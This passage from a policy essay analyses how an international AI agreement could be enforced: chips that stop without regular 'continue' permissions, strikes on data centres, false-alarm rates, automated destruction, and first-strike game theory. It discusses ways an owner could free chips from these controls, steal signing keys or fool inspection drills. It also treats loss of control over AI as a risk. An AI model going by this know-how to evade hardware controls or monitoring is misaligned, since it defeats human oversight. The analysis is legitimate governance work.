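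Shutdown could therefore fail without warning. If the owner had secretly freed its chips, the rival would find out only when it stopped sending messages and the chips kept running. Inspectors could reduce this risk with regular drills, in which they choose chips at random, withhold their permissions and check that they stop. A drill on 300 chips would probably expose an owner that had freed 1 percent of its chips. The inspectors would have to make sure the operator didn't swap the chips before the drill.

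The owner needs protection too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, since it would want that casing to be strong. They advise against letting a rival build the processor that checks permissions, because the rival could use a hidden flaw to restrict the chips in ways the owner had not agreed to. Each device could instead contain two processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. That would prevent either side from cheating through its own processor, but a fault in either processor could stop a chip whose owner had followed the rules.

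### Missiles, aircraft and the number of sites

A military strike could destroy the chips without waiting for permissions to expire. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour would take 15 minutes to cover 200 kilometres, the distance assumed earlier between the Chinese border and an American data centre in Mongolia. A ballistic missile would take about five minutes. Aircraft would take about as long as a cruise missile once in the air, but preparing them could take hours.

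These travel times are for forces that are ready to go. Armies do not normally keep weapons ready to attack data centres at a few minutes' notice. Under MACD they might have to, and the data centres' owner would then face that threat every day.

The number of sites could matter more than the speed of the weapons. Nobody knows how many foreign data centres MACD would involve, but existing cloud companies give some idea of the scale. According to *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026), Amazon's cloud division has 39 regions, each with at least three groups of data centres called availability zones. That is at least 117 zones, and Amazon does not usually say how many data centres they contain.

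If a state had to strike 100 sites, could hit 25 at a time and needed three hours between rounds, the last round would land nine hours after the first. The owner could use those hours to copy its model weights elsewhere and move work to sites not yet hit. The threatened state would therefore want enough weapons ready to strike every site at once. The agreement could make this easier by requiring a few very large data centres instead of many smaller ones, but these would also be easier to capture.

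Some strikes would fail. If each had a 90 percent chance of stopping its site, about ten of the 100 sites would survive the first round. They could still finish a 14-hour explosion in about 70 hours. A second round with the same success rate would leave one site, which would need about two weeks. But the attacker would first have to find out which sites were still running, and it is hard to tell from smoke over a building whether the machines inside still work.

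### Stopped chips and ruined chips

A data centre soon stops working without power or cooling, but its chips may be undamaged and could run again once the owner repaired the supply. Destroying the chips means physically damaging machines throughout the site, which takes more work and is harder to confirm from outside.

Stopping the chips temporarily can be enough to defeat a breakout. A site that is shut down for a month contributes nothing to an intelligence explosion that would have lasted 14 hours, as long as the rival can shut it down again if the owner repairs it. If the site is captured, however, the captor has time to repair the power supply or carry the chips away, so the owner needs the chips to be permanently unusable.

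Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy their own chips if the rival is about to take the site. Doing this by hand could take too long. Suppose a site has 800,000 chips in servers of eight. If 200 employees each wrecked one server a minute, they would need more than eight hours to destroy all 100,000 servers. In the earlier examples, helicopters arrived in about an hour and a ground column in five.

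The owner would therefore need to have installed a means of destruction beforehand. Petrie mentions chips that could destroy themselves when someone tampers with them, and Aarne and Petrie want inspectors to test a self-disabling mechanism on a sample of finished devices. A version the owner could trigger by command might finish in seconds, but the owner could also lose the whole data centre to an accident or a hacker.

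Requiring a second set of continue messages would be less drastic. Petrie notes that hardware controls could require approval from several parties before a chip runs. If American chips in Mongolia needed messages from both Washington and Beijing, and China captured them, they would stop working when their last American permission ran out. China could then spend months trying to get past the controls, so the owner would still have reason to destroy the chips if it had time.

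### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf show how hard it can be to repair a damaged site. On 1 March 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck two of the company's data centres in the UAE, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Chan quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged the structures and disrupted the power supply, and that water used to fight fires caused further damage. CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East* reports that the fire department at one UAE site shut off both the power and the backup generators while it fought the fire.

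Iranian drone strikes took two of Amazon's three availability zones in the UAE offline. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon's data centres have guards, fences and cameras, but these are meant to keep out intruders. The company also spreads its services over several zones so that one can take over from another. As Jabbour points out in *When data centres become targets*, engineers design such backup for equipment failures and ordinary outages, but the strikes hit several sites in the same region.

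Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain cloud region again later in March, and *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes further damage there around the start of April. Amazon then told customers that repairs would take months. On 3 September the database company MongoDB reported in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that its customers' systems in Bahrain were still not running and could not be moved elsewhere, and that those in the UAE still had serious problems.

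In mid-September, six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones and was still trying to recover the other two. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline and that data held only there was also lost. *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and was more than Amazon had designed its services to withstand.

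According to Amazon's notice, reproduced in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*, most customers had been able to restart in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Jabbour cites a Reuters report about an insurance platform in the UAE that needed regulators' approval to move its work abroad. A government in the middle of a breakout would not wait for such approval. If a rival destroyed only some of its data centres, the government would move their work to the rest.

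The strikes are good evidence that a few drones can stop a data centre for months. They are weaker evidence that drones can destroy the chips, because Amazon's notices describe damage to buildings, power and data but don't give the number of chips ruined. The strikes also hit general cloud data centres, not the giant AI sites in Plan A. Even with engineers on site, Amazon took until September to announce that one zone's data could not be recovered, whereas a rival would have to judge from satellite images within hours whether it had done enough damage.

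### Toulon, Remagen and Taiwan's chip factories

Armies have often tried to destroy valuable things before an enemy could take them. In two cases from the Second World War, one attempt succeeded and the other failed, and the side that failed had more warning on the day.

In November 1942 much of the French navy was in port at Toulon, on the Mediterranean coast. Germany occupied southern France on 11 November, so the crews had more than two weeks to prepare for an attempt to seize the ships. The navy had been under orders since 1940 not to let its ships fall into foreign hands, and crews had placed explosive charges on board.

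German troops reached Toulon before dawn on 27 November. They captured the admiral in charge of the port in his quarters, but his staff warned the fleet. The German tanks lost their way in the dockyard, and sentries at the gate delayed them further by asking for paperwork. The fleet's commander, Admiral Jean de Laborde, ordered the crews to sink their ships as the tanks came through the gate, about an hour after the first alarm. He did not have to ask his government first. The crews destroyed more than 70 vessels, including three battleships and seven cruisers. Germany got only a few smaller warships, most of them disarmed or badly damaged.

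The German army did much worse at Remagen on 7 March 1945. American troops came within sight of the Ludendorff railway bridge, one of the last standing across the Rhine, at about one in the afternoon. The Germans did not try to blow it up until more than two hours later, partly to get more of their own forces across. The electrical firing circuit failed, so a soldier went out under fire and lit a backup fuse by hand. The explosion only shook the bridge, and American soldiers ran across.

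The charge was too weak because the German engineers had asked for 600 kilograms of military explosive and received, that morning, 300 kilograms of a weaker industrial kind. Their commander had also arrived that day. The bridge collapsed ten days later, but by then the Americans had built others beside it.

An earlier accident had made the failure more likely. In October 1944 an American bomb set off the demolition charges on a bridge in Cologne. Hitler then ordered troops to install charges only when the enemy was close, and to blow up a bridge only on a written order from the officer in charge. Officers could expect punishment for acting too early as well as too late. After an expensive false shutdown at a data centre, governments might similarly lengthen the approval process or require more signatures, which would slow the system in a real emergency.

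The plans for Taiwan's chip factories depend on remote shutdown. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Dutch company ASML and its Taiwanese customer TSMC could remotely disable TSMC's most advanced lithography machines if China invaded. ASML had reportedly reassured Dutch officials that it could do this, and the Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion. Neither company confirmed the report at the time, and nobody has tried such a shutdown in a war.

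Such factories are also hard for a captor to use because they need constant help from abroad. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, told CNN in 2022 that an invader would find the factory inoperable without its connections to foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and engineering software. Finished AI chips depend less on their makers, and a captor with power and cooling could run them for years. Requiring continue messages would make the chips depend on someone outside the captor's control.

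At Toulon the crews had prepared to scuttle their ships before the alarm, and the local commander could give the order. At Remagen the explosives arrived on the last morning, and nobody knew whether they were strong enough to destroy the bridge. For a data centre, this suggests installing the means of destruction during construction and giving the site's managers clear authority to use them, though some governments might prefer to leave that decision to a machine. Remote shutdown has the clear advantage that engineers can test it every week by stopping a thousand chips and restarting them, whereas a full test of a demolition charge would destroy its target.

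### Using shutdown and force together

Plan A recommends both methods, partly for political reasons. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that some people thought the United States would never build its data centres in Mongolia, while others thought politicians would never trust a technical switch. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not know which objection would be harder to overcome.

Having both also makes complete failure less likely. If shutdown had a 10 percent chance of failing and force had a 20 percent chance, both would fail 2 percent of the time, provided the failures were unrelated. They might be related, because an owner preparing a breakout would try to free its chips and protect its buildings at the same time.

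Shutdown would reduce the number of sites the rival had to attack. If the rival stopped sending messages to 100 sites and 95 shut down, it would need to strike only the five that kept running. It would also have good evidence that the owner had tampered with those five, because a compliant chip can't run without permission. The rival would have to wait for the permissions to run out before it knew which sites had shut down. This would take a day if permissions lasted 24 hours.

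A strike on the power supply could shorten that wait. In Petrie's design, a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, and it needs a new permission to start again. If a strike cut off a site's power completely, even briefly, a chip with 20 hours left would lose all of them. The rival would not have to destroy the chips or keep the power off, because it could withhold the messages they need to restart. Governments could then choose permissions that last a day or more, so that a broken cable would be less likely to shut down honest owners' chips, and rely on strikes when a breakout was moving too fast to wait for permissions to expire.

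Force would also be useful after the first day, because the owner of a stopped data centre would still have the chips and could start looking for ways around the controls. Without a military threat nearby, the owner might have months to do so. A rival that could strike again or send in inspectors could limit what the owner did in that time.

The combination is much less useful to an owner facing capture, because the rival controls the continue messages and has the stronger forces nearby. The owner would need its own continue messages, so that it could stop the chips after a capture, and its own means of destroying the chips on site. Both would have to be in place before the data centre opened, since the rival would have little reason to allow them once a crisis had begun.

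## Would a government decide in time?

Missiles or continue messages can stop a breakout only after a government decides to act. The 3.5-day example allowed 36 hours for that decision, more than for any other step. A leader could give the order in minutes, but might wait for better evidence or conclude that acting was not worth the consequences. Forethought worries more about this decision than about slow detection or destruction, because a state with good monitors and missiles ready could still choose not to strike.

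### Why retaliation discourages the wrong state

Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent an attack, and retaliation falls on the attacker. The United States refrains from bombing Russia because Russia would bomb it back. MACD is meant to prevent a breakout, which does not destroy anything. The first state to destroy something is the one enforcing the agreement, and it can expect to lose its own data centres in return. Fear of retaliation therefore deters states from enforcing the agreement but not from breaking it.

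Suppose the United States starts a forbidden intelligence explosion in Mongolia and China finds out. If China destroys the American data centres, both countries lose theirs, whereas both keep them if it joins the race instead. Forethought points out that destruction would bring certain and enormous losses, which citizens and companies would feel immediately, while the danger of joining the race is uncertain and lies in the future. Destroying the data centres would not put China ahead either, because the United States might already have copied its work elsewhere and would have far more compute in cold storage.

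Giving up the data centres would do more economic harm the longer the deal had lasted. Companies and governments worldwide are spending almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Losing that investment would be a severe shock, but most people would still have jobs the next day. 80,000 Hours reports that in Plan A's scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. The rest live largely on a "citizen's dividend", which the government pays out of the wealth that AI creates. Astral Codex Ten explains that the scenario pegs this dividend to compute, so a president who gave up the country's data centres would probably cut nearly every voter's income.

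The losses might extend beyond the data centres. A cheater that kept its chip factories could soon build more compute, and with enough robots it could also rebuild the factories if they were destroyed. Plan A therefore confines AI-run industry to special economic zones that the other state can monitor and destroy. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes the scenario's limits for the United States in 2032 as 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat in full would destroy most of the physical economy. It expects companies to lobby fiercely against doing so, and notes that Nvidia alone got the US government to lift export controls on its chips.

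According to the review, rebuilding would be a small problem at the start of the deal and a larger one later. The review also raises the question of how reliable the arrangements would be for bombing the robots or having them destroy themselves. To stop a breakout in the early 2030s, a government might have to sacrifice only its data centres, but by the end of the decade it might have to sacrifice most of its industry too.

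States have attacked rivals' dangerous technology before. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither attack required it to give up a reactor of its own.

### When destruction would still be worth the cost

Kokotajlo accepts that the costs are huge. His answer is that a government would pay them to prevent something worse. A state that expects an uncontrolled intelligence explosion to kill its people, or to leave them at a rival's mercy, has good reason to act even if its economy suffers badly. If destruction would prevent the disaster, the state should go ahead when:

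chance the breakout is real × chance it would end in disaster × harm from the disaster > cost of destruction

Suppose a government scores the harm from the disaster at 100 and the harm from losing its data centres at 40. If it is certain that the breakout is real, it should destroy the data centres whenever it puts the chance of disaster above 40 percent. This would be an easy decision for someone who shares Kokotajlo's view that a race would more likely than not end in loss of control.

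Plan A would make the decision harder over time. If years of safety research cut the chance of disaster to 10 percent, the left side of the formula would fall to 10. If the cost rose to 70 because factories and robots had to be destroyed too, the government would have to put the chance of disaster above 70 percent to justify acting. The threat is therefore most credible in the first years of the deal, when a breakout would also take longest. By the late 2030s, leaders would have less reason to act and much less time to decide.

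Forethought adds that presidents will change and that public support for the slowdown may fade. According to Friedman, the plan's own analysis gives a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Arms control agreements have a mixed record. Astral Codex Ten observes that the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

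Governments may fear a rival's use of AI for longer than they fear AI itself. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that other countries would also destroy the chips if they expected the United States to reach superintelligence and then conquer the world. Progress in alignment would not remove this motive and might strengthen it, since an AI that reliably obeyed Washington would be more useful for conquest. Destroying the chips might give China months rather than hours to negotiate or prepare, even if it left China with a smaller share of the world's compute.

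The threat of a response can deter a cheater even if the response isn't certain. If the cheater would lose as much from destruction as it would gain from a successful breakout, a 50 percent chance of a response is enough. But if it would gain four times as much as it would lose, the chance has to be above 80 percent, and a government that has visibly hesitated in earlier disputes might not convince anyone that the chance is that high.

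Kokotajlo also considers an open breakout, in which other governments might be "too chicken" to act. He argues that they would hold back only if they thought the project would probably turn out fine, so the danger would be lower than in today's race. But a leader might also hold back because of an election, pressure from industry or fear of a war, none of which would make the AI safer.

### Radar and expert opinion

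*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that a government would know when to respond. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect missiles and bombers, so each nuclear power knows that the other would see a launch, and each knows that the other knows this. The paper argues that nuclear deterrence would be much weaker if the only sign of a launch were the judgement of a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, that one had happened or might have happened. It expects MACD to rely on similarly uncertain evidence. Leaders who saw this would expect MACD to be less likely to stop a dangerous AI project and more likely to be triggered for some unrelated reason.

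Some violations would be about as clear as a missile launch. A government would not need a panel of experts to recognise a violation if an operator expelled the inspectors or ran a model that was not on the approved list. The comparison is much stronger for permitted research that turns out to be dangerous. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills while it works. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators see no problem. Both can read the company's research, so better monitoring would not settle the disagreement.

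In the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other over the phone, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, countries ban whatever a majority of them consider unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power. The critic asks, "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" and objects that the deal is incomplete, because it has detailed arrangements for watching and destroying compute but almost none for settling disputes before that point.

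Adding a procedure may be difficult. With only two parties, nobody can break a tie, and the critic doubts that either the United States or China would let other countries cast the deciding vote. The critic's model is the World Trade Organization, which is supposed to settle disputes by rules instead of by the strength of the countries involved. But those rules helped only while the strongest members went along with them. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019.

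One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still preferred its choice, but would welcome a better design. Even without one, the author thought that open research and MACD would improve on the present situation, in which countries muddle through case by case. The critic made the radar comparison in response to this reply, so the reply does not address it.

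In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says the team's "number one concern" is that regulators will approve something very dangerous, and he thinks any plan for building superintelligence has this problem. He proposes publishing research logs in real time, so that regulators, like a court, can hear rival companies argue that a project is dangerous and its owner argue that it is safe. For disputes that do not justify destruction, he suggests tariffs, extra controls or even excluding a country from the next Olympics.

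These measures suit an argument like the one about continual learning, which could run for months before anyone built a dangerous system. Rival companies would have a motive to exaggerate the danger, but regulators could take that into account. A two-week breakout, however, would be over before a tariff had any effect.

Lie detection could help settle the facts of a dispute faster. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, the scenario assumes that lie detectors will eventually work reliably on both people and AIs, so an accused government could quickly prove its innocence and would need an excuse to refuse the test. The review estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that this will happen in time. Even a perfect lie detector would not help if Chinese officials sincerely believed that a dangerous project was safe.

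### How often an alarm would be real

Suppose a breakout attempt occurs on one day in 1,000, and the monitors catch every attempt but also raise a false alarm on one in 100 of the other days. Over 100,000 days, there would be 100 real alarms and 999 false ones, so about 9 percent of the alarms would be real.

Even if a detector never missed an attempt, ten out of eleven of its alarms would therefore be false, because real attempts are so rare. That assumes an attempt on one day in 1,000, or one every two years and nine months, which is a high rate. If attempts came once in 30 years, fewer than 1 percent of the alarms would be real.

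If there is a 9 percent chance that the breakout is real, the left side of the earlier formula cannot exceed 9, even if a real breakout would certainly end in disaster. That is well below the 40 assigned to destroying the data centres. A government that destroyed them because of one such alarm would be making a bad mistake, and its rival would know it was unlikely to do so.

The chance that an attempt is real rises quickly as more detectors raise the alarm. The table shows this chance when several detectors, each as good as the first, go off on the same day.

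| Detectors in agreement | Attempts on one day in 1,000 | Attempts once in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Two | 91 percent | 48 percent |
| Three | 99.9 percent | 99 percent |

As with mismatched records, these figures hold only if the mistakes are independent. For example, a power meter and a network monitor would both react to a licensed training run that someone had forgotten to register. It would help more to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a power reading, a mismatch in the records and a report from an inspector inside the building. Collecting all three takes time, which is why the 3.5-day example allowed 24 hours for confirmation.

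An owner facing capture has a different calculation, because it will lose the chips anyway if the alarm is real. It should destroy them if:

chance the alarm is real × harm if the rival gets the chips > chance the alarm is false × value of the chips

If there is a 9 percent chance that the alarm is real, the harm would have to be about ten times the value of the chips to justify destroying them, while at 50 percent it would only have to exceed their value. The owner has less to give up than a state trying to stop a breakout, so the owner's threat is easier to believe, but the owner may have only an hour to decide.

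### The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The nuclear powers had false alarms even with radar and satellites. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and established within about six minutes that the alarm was false.

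On 3 June 1980, displays at American command posts showed incoming missiles again. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors themselves showed nothing. The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip, which set off another false alarm three days later.

Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, described in his memoirs how one of the alarms of this period reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night. An aide told Brzezinski by phone that the Soviet Union had launched hundreds of missiles, and then that it had launched 2,200. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning him when the aide called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

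Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar could not yet confirm that he was right, because real missiles would not have come into its view for several more minutes. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

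Petrov's reasoning resembles the 9 percent calculation. A surprise attack was so unlikely beforehand that one alarm from an unproven system was probably wrong. The Americans could also check a second kind of sensor, and a state watching for a breakout would need one too. But within about half an hour of a missile alarm, it is clear whether the missiles were real. A government that waited for equally definite proof of a breakout might not get it until its rival had a superintelligence.

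MACD would give leaders far more time than Carter had. Even the 14-hour explosion calculated for 2040 is at least 120 times as long as the three to seven minutes in Gates's account. The Cold War cases show that trained staff with rehearsed procedures can assess an alarm in minutes. They are weak evidence of how fast a leader would order an attack, because the right response each time was to do nothing. A president who had to wreck the national economy within hours would have no precedent to follow.

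### Letting AI systems order destruction

Forethought suggests that, as the stock of compute grows, governments program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval when the systems detect a violation. This would eliminate the 36 hours of deliberation, and a cheater could no longer hope that a frightened or heavily lobbied president would back down.

False alarms would become much more dangerous, however. An automated system that relied on the single detector from the earlier example would wrongly destroy the data centres after about 100 days on average. If two independent detectors both had to raise the alarm, the system would strike by mistake about once every 27 years. But both countries would have such a system, so the chance of at least one mistaken strike within ten years would be 52 percent. With three detectors, the chance would fall below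 1 percent, provided that no single fault or hacker could affect all three.

The Soviet Union faced a similar choice with Perimeter, a system for retaliating if a nuclear strike killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, its designers considered making it fully automatic but left the last step to officers in a bunker. The officers could order a launch only if the leadership had activated the system beforehand, contact with Moscow had failed and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Nuclear explosions are much harder to misidentify than AI experiments. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An attack on data centres could be carried out without nuclear weapons, but it could still start a nuclear war.

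Governments might want automated destruction several years before they could trust an AI to carry it out. By the earlier calculation, a 3.5-day response could become too slow in mid-2034. But for most of the 2030s, Plan A keeps AIs confined to secure data centres because their developers cannot fully trust them. Astral Codex Ten says the scenario does not give AIs the final say over nuclear weapons until around 2040, after people have become very certain that the AIs are aligned.

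The two systems would also have different powers. The AI in charge of the nuclear missiles would refuse an order to launch them from, for example, the leader of a coup. If it malfunctioned by refusing too often, no missiles would be launched. Forethought's system could start an attack, so one malfunction could destroy a large part of the world economy. Leaders could keep the right to cancel a strike within an hour, but they would then face the pressure to spare the data centres during that hour.

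Governments could also leave the decision to people but agree on the triggers beforehand. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests this in a post that thezvi quotes, as a way for people who disagree about AI to make a deal. They would become more open to a slowdown if, say, unemployment passed 25 percent or a super-pandemic broke out. Optimists could sign because they expect none of this to happen, and pessimists because they expect it will. A treaty could similarly list triggers for MACD, such as the expulsion of inspectors.

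thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, since people have rushed past many supposed red lines. The American response to chemical weapons in Syria supports some of that doubt. In 2012 President Barack Obama called their use a red line. When the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin a year later, he asked Congress to approve a strike and then accepted a Russian proposal for Syria to surrender its stockpile instead. The threat had some effect, but he did not carry it out.

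### Stopping the chips before deciding whether to destroy them

In the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Several advisers wanted to bomb them, but after six days of secret discussion he announced a naval blockade, which he could lift later and which gave Moscow time to back down. If the government in the 3.5-day example also took six days to decide, its whole response would take eight days. That would be fast enough for a breakout in 2033 but not for one in 2040.

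MACD could borrow the "escalation ladders" that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed for MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but only some of the steps would work quickly enough against a breakout.

| Step | How soon it would slow a breakout | Can the rival reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand records and access | Only if the owner gives in | Yes |
| Impose tariffs or export controls | Months, if at all | Yes |
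| Withhold continue messages | Within a day, if permissions last 24 hours | Yes, apart from the lost work |
| Strike the power supply | Minutes after launch | No, and repairs could take months |
| Destroy the chips | Minutes to hours | No |

Withholding continue messages is the only step in the table that is both fast and reversible. It is reasonable even when an alarm has a 9 percent chance of being real, because a day without AI would do far less harm than losing the data centres for good. With one false alarm every 100 days and a 24-hour pause for each, the owner would lose about 1 percent of its computing time. If the two countries had equally good detectors and each paused whenever the other did, both would lose about 2 percent. That would still be expensive in an economy that runs on AI, and hospitals and other essential services would need protected compute or a backup.

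The agreement could make the pause automatic. For example, two alarms on the same day could stop the messages that keep the chips running until officials from both countries agreed to restart them. If a government couldn't decide what to do, the chips would then stay off, whereas under a system that needs an order to destroy them, the breakout would continue. Forethought's worry that a few days of deliberation could be fatal would apply only to chips that kept running. Governments would also need to trust a computer much less if it could only pause chips than if it could launch missiles.

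A pause would also give governments something close to the clear signal that the critic says is missing, because only chips that the owner had tampered with should keep running. Inspectors could detect running chips with a power meter, without judging what the chips were computing. A treaty could make that detection the trigger for military force, and leaders would find it easier to act on than a disagreement among AI researchers.

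Each side would worry that the other might pause its chips too freely, out of nervousness or to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute. The agreement could allow each country a fixed number of pauses a year, as the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each. With three or four false alarms a year, a limit of eight would usually be enough. But a state planning a breakout might set off harmless alarms on purpose until its rival had used up its pauses, so pauses based on evidence from several independent detectors should probably not count towards the limit.

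If an American president announced a breakout project and China withheld its messages under this arrangement, the United States would presumably withhold its own, and both economies would lose money every hour. Neither government would have destroyed anything, so they could still negotiate. They would have until one of them could no longer bear the pause or got its chips running without the other's permission.

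## Could one side strike first and keep its own compute?

A pause puts pressure on both governments only if both lose their AI. A state that had secretly found a way to run its own chips without its rival's permission could switch off the rival's chips and keep using its own. For example, China might spend several months finding a way to run its chips in Canada without American permission. It would then stop sending continue messages to the American chips in Mongolia, strike any sites that kept running, and try to prevent the United States from destroying the Chinese sites. If everything worked, the United States would lose most of its AI within about a day and China would keep its own.

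Kokotajlo assumes that the victim would retaliate. Whether he is right depends on what the victim could still do after its chips had stopped.

### What the victim needs to strike back

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that a country deters an attack only if it can strike back with whatever survives. Many writers in the 1950s thought instead that two countries with hydrogen bombs automatically deterred each other. One journalist had supposed that ten bombers with hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter a country with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put each bomber's chance of surviving the first attack at about one in a million, even if all ten stood in separate shelters.

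He listed six hurdles for any force that is meant to retaliate. All of them have a counterpart under MACD.

| Wohlstetter's hurdle | Counterpart under MACD |
|---|---|
| Operate for years at a bearable cost, without accidents | Locks and weapons that do not stop honest data centres by mistake |
| Survive the attack | Sensors, launchers and message equipment that outlast the first strike |
| Make the decision and communicate it | Leaders, or deputies with authority, who can still reach their forces |
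| Reach enemy territory | Weapons within range of the attacker's data centres |
| Get through active defences | Missiles that air defences around the sites cannot stop |
| Destroy the target despite shelters and dispersal | Enough force to stop chips in strong or scattered buildings |

Retaliation has to clear every hurdle, so the chances multiply. A missile force with a 90 percent chance of clearing each of the last five would clear all five 59 percent of the time.

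The victim must also be able to do all this without the compute it has just lost, which would take planning in a world where AI does most of the work. If the software that reads satellite images and routes military messages ran in Mongolia, losing the data centres would deprive the armed forces of much of their surveillance and communications. Each country would need some military computers at home that its rival could not switch off, or enough trained people to manage without them. The rival would want to count those computers, because a large reserve could also run a covert AI project.

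Continue messages make retaliation much easier, because the victim does not have to do anything. If Chinese missiles destroyed the American equipment that signs permissions, the Chinese chips in Canada would stop when their last permissions ran out. China could avoid this only by freeing its chips beforehand, which random drills might expose, or by stealing the signing key and issuing its own permissions. In peacetime, however, a fire at the American signing centre would also shut down Chinese AI. Backup centres would reduce that risk, but each would hold another copy of the key that could be stolen.

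Disarming the victim by force would be far more dangerous. The American weapons that threaten the Chinese data centres would be in the United States, so China would have to attack the American homeland to destroy them. MACD places data centres abroad to avoid such an attack. A Chinese government willing to risk nuclear war would not need MACD as an excuse. Otherwise, it would have to rely on tampering with the locks.

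The victim's weapons still have to be hard to destroy. Wohlstetter warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that unprotected missiles at fixed overseas bases would probably not survive a well-coordinated attack. He added that a force able to stop only a badly executed attack might look as if its owner meant to strike first. Launchers parked in the open beside a border would have both problems, and mobile or hidden ones would have fewer.

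A treaty that allowed each side very few weapons could make a first strike easier. *The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) argues, using limits on missiles as an example, that the danger of surprise attack can reverse the usual answers about disarmament. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles, one for each of its rival's data centres, and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying the missile it targets. If the state has 200 missiles, an attacker can cut them to 100 by firing 200 of its own. If the state has 400, the attacker needs 800, and if it has 800, the attacker needs 2,400. A first strike can therefore be harder when both sides have more missiles.

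### When a first strike pays

Suppose an unanswered first strike is worth 10 to the attacker and an answered one costs it 40. If doing nothing is worth zero and the chance of retaliation is p, then:

value of striking = 10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p = 10 − 50p

Striking pays if p is below 20 percent. At exactly 20 percent, the attacker has four chances in five of gaining 10 and one in five of losing 40, which cancel out. More generally:

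highest chance of retaliation at which striking pays = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

Retaliation can deter even when it is quite unreliable. A first strike against the missile force that works 59 percent of the time has an expected value of about −20 for the attacker. The attacker is deterred by the size of its potential loss, so anything that protected its data centres would weaken deterrence. If defences cut that loss from 40 to 10, a first strike would have a positive expected value whenever the chance of retaliation was below 50 percent.

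The attacker would act on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. A government whose engineers were sure they had freed every chip might put p at 10 percent and attack, even if the true figure was 60 percent. Wohlstetter argued that the attacker faces much less uncertainty than the victim, because it can study the victim's weaknesses for years and choose the moment that suits it best. He was replying to some contemporaries who thought this kind of uncertainty would make any attacker cautious.

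### Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Doing nothing is worth zero only to a state that does not expect an attack. Suppose a state would lose 40 if its rival struck first, and puts the chance of that at q. Waiting is then worth −40q, and striking pays if:

p < 20 percent + 80 percent × q

| Chance that the rival will strike first | Striking pays if the chance of retaliation is below |
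|---|---|
| 0 | 20 percent |
| 10 percent | 28 percent |
| 25 percent | 40 percent |
| 50 percent | 60 percent |

In the last row, a 59 percent chance of retaliation no longer deters the state from attacking, because it thinks it may be about to lose its compute anyway.

Its rival can make the same calculation. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how the chance of war might grow when each side fears that the other will attack out of fear. He gave the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling asked whether such fears could compound even between two rational players who understood their predicament.

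A simple calculation shows how they might. Suppose that in a tense week each government has a 2 percent chance of striking for reasons of its own, and that every percentage point of danger from the other side adds k points to this. If the two governments are alike, then:

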